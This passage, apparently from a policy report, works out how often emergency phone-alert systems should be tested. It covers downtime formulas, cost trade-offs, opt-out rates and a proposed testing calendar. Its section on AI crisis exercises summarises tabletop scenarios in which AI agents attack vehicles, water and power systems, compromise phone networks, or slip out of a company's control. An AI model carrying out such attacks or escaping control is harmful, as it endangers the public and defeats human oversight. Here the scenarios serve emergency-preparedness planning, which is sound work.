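(0.08 × 1/12)/2 + (0.02 × 3)/2 = 0.0033 + 0.03, or about 3.3 per cent.

| Closed test | Full test | Out of action |
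|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Every three years | 3.3% |
| Weekly | Every three years | 3.1% |
| Monthly | Yearly | 1.3% |
| Monthly | Every six months | 0.8% |

An authority that already runs monthly closed tests should therefore run the full test more often. Moving from monthly to weekly closed tests adds 40 tests a year and reduces downtime by only about a quarter of a percentage point, whereas two extra full tests every three years reduce it by two points. The case for full tests is stronger still if the closed test finds fewer faults than people think. If it found only half of all faults, downtime would be 7.7 per cent with full tests every three years and 2.7 per cent with yearly ones.

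However often officials test, some faults will stay hidden until a real emergency, because even a full test will miss some. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it "overly optimistic" in many applications to assume that a test reveals every hidden failure, partly because creating realistic conditions can be dangerous. For example, no government would cut the power to a city's phone masts to check that an alert still gets through.

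A full test can be limited to one county and still reveal faults that appear only on ordinary phones. In the FCC's 2022 exercise, for example, many phones outside the target area sounded the alert when they should have stayed silent. Authorities could also make closed tests more thorough by including some volunteers' ordinary phones. British technical tests go only to a very small number of specialist handsets, so they will not reveal a problem with an old Android phone.

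### Balancing the cost of a test against the cost of a failure

If tests were free, officials would run them constantly. Let *k* be the cost of one test, *e* the number of real emergencies a year, and *L* the extra loss when an alert fails in one of them. Tests cost *k*/*T* a year. Failed alerts cost *e* × *L* × *rT*/2 a year on average, because the system is out of action for *rT*/2 of the time. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

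*T* = √(2*k* / (*r* × *e* × *L*)).

An invented country of 10 million people is deciding how often to hold a public test. A test that takes half a minute of each person's time uses about 83,000 hours, worth $1.7 million at $20 an hour. Staff and a survey bring *k* to $2 million. In this example, a failed alert would cost $500 million in deaths and injuries that a working alert could have prevented. The country already holds monthly closed tests, so the relevant *r* is 0.02, the rate of faults that only the public test can find. With one emergency every five years, *e* is 0.2 and the best interval is √(4 million / 2 million), or about 1.4 years.

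Most of these inputs are hard to estimate, but for AI incidents *e* is by far the hardest. Only *e* changes in the next table.

| Emergencies that need an alert | *e* | Best interval between public tests |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 | 8 months |
| One every 5 years | 0.2 | 17 months |
| One every 50 years | 0.02 | 4.5 years |
| One every 500 years | 0.002 | 14 years |

Because the interval depends on the square root of *e*, a hundredfold error in *e* changes the interval only tenfold, but the range of possible intervals is still very wide. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, an October 2026 Tom's Hardware summary of an Axios story, reported that many industry experts expected a major AI incident within six to 12 months. Taken literally, this would put *e* at between one and two a year. But a major incident somewhere in the world may not endanger the public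 in this country. The July 2026 breaches, for example, alarmed the whole industry but would not have justified a phone alert anywhere.

The record of past alerts is some evidence for a lower figure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has never sent a national alert in an emergency, though phones have been able to receive them since 2012. But fourteen years without one is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.2 a year, or one every five years (the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of years). The record is also weak evidence about AI, because for most of that time no AI system could have attacked a water company by itself.

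The country does not need to settle this argument, because the same alert system also warns of floods, fires and chemical leaks. Suppose that those hazards require an alert once every ten years and that a failed alert would do just as much harm. If AI adds an emergency only every 500 years, the best interval between tests is about two years. If AI adds one every five years, it is 14 months, and if AI adds one a year, it is seven months. Including the other hazards therefore narrows the range from between eight months and 14 years to between seven months and two years.

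When nobody knows *e*, it is safer to test somewhat too often, provided the tests themselves do little damage. If AI were the only hazard and caused one emergency every 50 years, testing yearly would cost about $1.2 million a year more than testing at the best interval of 4.5 years. If emergencies instead happened every year, testing every 4.5 years would cost about $16 million a year more than testing at the best interval, while testing yearly would cost only about $0.7 million a year more.

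### How little a few successes prove

An authority needs far more tests than most people would guess to learn its failure rate from its own test record. If each alert has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* successes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which that run would have only a 5 per cent chance, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

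| Successes with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | The number of national tests Britain has held |
| 12 | 22% | A year of monthly tests |
| 38 | 8% | The FCC's local tests of 2022 |
| 59 | 5% | Five years of monthly tests |

After two perfect national tests, a British official who knew nothing else about the system could therefore not rule out a failure rate as high as 78 per cent, so two successes alone are weak evidence that it is reliable. The 78 per cent is an upper limit, and the best guess would be lower. Engineers also know a good deal from the design, and the networks send millions of ordinary messages every day.

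RAND's survey of more than 80,000 Americans gives a precise estimate of how many phones sounded on one afternoon in October 2023, but it counts as only one test of whether FEMA's gateway will work on another day. Evidence accumulates faster if counties test separately and share their results, as in the FCC's exercise, though one county's success is weaker evidence about another that uses different software.

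Pooling helps with rare faults too. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a component tested every year would pass about 56 tests on average before failing one. A site with 25 of these components would find a failure about every two years. A single county may never learn how often its equipment fails, but a national register of every failed test could give a useful estimate of *r* within a few years.

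Any such record also goes out of date when the software changes, so fifty successes with last year's version do not show that this year's works. The record also covers only the hours tested. Successful tests at 2 p.m. do not show that anyone will answer the duty phone at 4 a.m.

### Do tests make people switch alerts off?

Some people dislike public tests enough to turn alerts off. This may be the biggest drawback of public testing, and the $2 million in the example does not account for it. In Britain, surveys after the 2023 test suggested that fewer than 5 per cent of people had turned alerts off, and perhaps only 2 or 3 per cent. Hargreaves said officials had feared a higher figure.

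The American figures are higher. According to the French periodical Risques Infos, 17 per cent of the 80,171 people in RAND's survey said they had switched off at least some alerts. The share was below 5 per cent in six states but 29.5 per cent in Texas. National tests are unlikely to explain that difference, because people in every state received the same ones. Amber Alerts, which are issued for abducted children, are a more plausible explanation. According to CBS News, the RAND study found that people were most likely to opt out in the states that issued the most Amber Alerts. Texas issues far more of these than any other state, including a record 54 in 2024, the year after the survey.

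Frequent real alerts therefore seem to do more harm than occasional tests. The evidence is only a comparison between states, though, and Texans may differ from other Americans in other ways. They also receive many weather warnings. A journalist told Texas Standard that the area around Austin and San Antonio had received more than a dozen flash flood alerts in May and June of one year.

If people who opt out never switch alerts back on, even a small opt-out rate could cancel the benefit of extra tests. Moving from a full test every three years to one every year reduces downtime by two percentage points, but adds nearly seven tests over a decade. If 0.6 per cent of people opted out for good after each test, the average loss over the decade would also be about two points. Britain's 2 or 3 per cent is well above that rate. But most people who hate the siren will probably turn alerts off after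 the first test, so fewer should opt out after later ones. Officials should measure opt-outs after each test, and hold public tests less often if more than about one person in 200 still opts out each time.

Americans cannot opt out of national alerts, so somebody annoyed by a national test might turn off local warnings instead. Officials could reduce this risk by using the test notice to explain which settings matter. The Conversation's *Nationwide test of wireless emergency alert system could test people's patience* advises readers to find out whether local agencies test their alerts and to make sure they receive those tests. A public test that prompts such checks can also lead some people who had switched alerts off by accident to turn them back on.

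The notice should avoid politicians' names. Before the 2018 American test, researchers told some people that the Trump administration would be testing the system. Good Authority's *New data show how Americans really reacted to nationwide cellphone alert* reports that this reduced Democrats' support for the government's ability to send emergency alerts by 7 per cent and their willingness to give up privacy for safety by 11 per cent.

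There is less evidence about weariness, where people leave alerts on but stop paying attention. One British MP said that a few constituents were fed up after a single test. Hargreaves said that other countries and the government's own research both supported using alerts sparingly. A yearly half-minute test seems unlikely to tire anyone, but a monthly one on every phone might, and it would reduce downtime by only about another percentage point.

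### Hidden phones and tests that go wrong

For a few people, a test can be dangerous. Somebody living with a violent partner may keep a secret phone to call for help, and the siren would reveal it. Lord Harris raised the same concern about police informants. These people can turn alerts off, but Lord Harris could not find the setting, and others will struggle too. Officials should announce the date weeks ahead and give clear instructions to refuges and helplines, which can pass them on privately. For the same reason, no authority should hold a surprise test on the public's phones. Unannounced drills are useful for testing the duty desk, and they can be run without setting off sirens outside the building.

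Every test also creates a chance of error. Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill. More than 2,000 American bodies can use IPAWS, and one practice message a month from each would total about 24,000 a year. If one in 10,000 of those went to the public by accident, the country would have two or three false alerts a year. Extra practice is worthwhile only if the practice system cannot send messages to the public. Britain's training mode shows the word "training" across the top of the screen and keeps the message on a closed loop.

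Some mistakes in public tests are useful because they reveal faults nobody would have thought to look for. The 2023 British test contained misspelt Welsh because the software corrected the last word of any text that had no space after its final full stop. Typing a space fixes the fault, which could have changed a street name in a real alert.

### What AI crisis exercises reveal

The formulas above concern equipment, but people have often caused the delays in real emergencies. Finding out how officials would decide in an AI incident requires putting them through a simulated one. Researchers have run such simulations since at least 2025, mostly with national policymakers and analysts rather than duty officers.

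The most detailed published account is still Smith and colleagues' report on four exercises. In each, a group of 10 to 16 people played for two hours without preparation. In the opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively, but doubted that the government knew which ones to choose or could coordinate with the companies that ran them.

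Two of the four groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought that civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that this could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group resolved the disagreement, although both thought the government needed an effective message. An alert would have failed at this point because nobody had decided what protective action people should take. It is much better to discover this in a game than while writing an alert during a real incident.

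Players in one run also pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the phone networks the players needed to coordinate the response. A drill in which the officer can easily phone everyone may therefore leave out the hardest part. At least once a year, the organisers should announce halfway through a drill that the phones have stopped working.

Other exercises have found similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one in which players had to act on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every possibility, which is another reason to prepare messages according to an incident's effects instead of its cause.

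RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven games about a foreign campaign to exploit public anger at AI. State and local officials might face such an attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The report recommends that governments form partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers an exercise on biological threats, in which the proposed improvements included better biological surveillance and early warning. These matter for public alerts because an alert system is little use against a pathogen that nobody has detected.

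RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 of these games, held between June 2025 and February 2026. Because the games are discussions, they are much better for finding missing plans than for measuring speed. In Smith's exercises, a two-hour meeting covered a week of the crisis. A county that wants to know whether it can warn people within 20 minutes needs a timed drill of its own duty desk.

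AI companies also hold exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, describes their preparations for the aftermath of a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware, the scenarios include failures of power, water, finance and telecommunications, and one concern is how to educate Congress afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. These exercises would be more useful to the public if companies began them by calling an alerting authority. The company would find out whether it had the right number, and the duty officer would learn what a developer can and can't say in the first five minutes.

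### A calendar for AI alerts

The calendar below is a proposal based on these arguments, not an established standard. A country with better data on its own faults and costs should change the intervals.

| Test | How often | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic link check | Daily | Software sends a dummy message to the test gateway and warns staff if no reply comes back |
| Closed sending test | Monthly, for every duty officer | The officer completes a prepared message and sends it to the test gateway and, where the network allows, a few volunteers' phones |
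| Decision drill with a developer | Quarterly | A developer or utility phones in a mock report, and an observer times the decision |
| Public test | Yearly, or every two years if many people opt out | Ordinary phones, radio and television receive a test message, and a survey follows |

The daily check is worthwhile mainly because it costs little to run and needs no staff unless something is wrong. If it could find half of all faults, running it daily instead of monthly would reduce downtime by only about 0.2 percentage points, but it would catch an expired certificate or a cut connection within a day. A second computer should raise the alarm if the daily message fails to arrive, since otherwise a broken checker would look the same as a healthy system. During a suspected cyberattack, the authority could run the check every few minutes.

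The monthly closed test applies FEMA's practice rule to each officer rather than only to each office. Six officers each spending ten minutes a month would take 12 hours a year in total, which is a modest amount of time.

Drills with developers need to be fairly frequent because contact details go out of date much faster than equipment breaks. Suppose a company's emergency contact changes about once every two years and nobody tells the authority. With a yearly check, the authority's contact details would be wrong about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent with a quarterly check. If there are too many developers for each to take part in a full drill every quarter, the duty desk can at least ring those that don't. Monthly drills would provide better practice, but each one takes several people half a day, and a company that resents them may send someone junior.

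Even four successful quarterly drills in a row would prove little, because the failure rate could still be as high as 53 per cent. Drills are meant to find and remove delays, so the observer's notes on how long each step took are more valuable than a pass mark. The authority should also vary the hour of the drill and the type of incident.

The interval between public tests is the hardest to choose. In the invented country, the best interval was 17 months if emergencies happened once every five years, and a yearly test was the safer choice if that rate was badly wrong. Hargreaves expected that officials would probably advise British ministers to test every two years. That interval is defensible because, with monthly closed tests, the difference in downtime between testing every year and every two years is only about one percentage point, and testing every two years gives people half as many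 reasons to switch alerts off. An interval of three years or more is harder to defend for a system that might have to cope with a new kind of attack.

Testing phones and broadcasting at different times of year would also help. If each had a hidden fault every ten years and was tested once a year, both would be out of action together about 0.33 per cent of the time with tests on the same day, but 0.21 per cent with tests six months apart. Separate tests would also reveal a fault in something they share, such as the gateway, sooner. But they cannot reveal an overload like the one on Germany's first warning day, so every few years the country should test everything at once, with several authorities sending alerts in more than one language.

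Some events should lead to an extra test without waiting for the next date:

- A change of software, supplier or network equipment. The test should cover everything the change could affect, including ordinary phones if necessary.
- A repair. Hargreaves said he would be fully confident in Three's only after further technical tests.
- A break-in or a stolen password at the authority, its software supplier or a broadcaster.
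- A false alert, a late one, or a drill in which the officer missed the time limit.
- A new developer, a new duty officer or a change in the law on who may send alerts. A closed test or a drill is enough for these.
- A government plan to shut down an essential service, if there is time. Officials should test the link to the affected area before they depend on it.

A real alert can replace a public test if the authority surveys people in the area within a day or two and publishes the results. It should not replace the decision drills, because an officer who handled a flood well may never have spoken to an AI company. Officials should postpone a public test during a local emergency or an unexplained power or phone failure, because people might confuse the test with a real warning.
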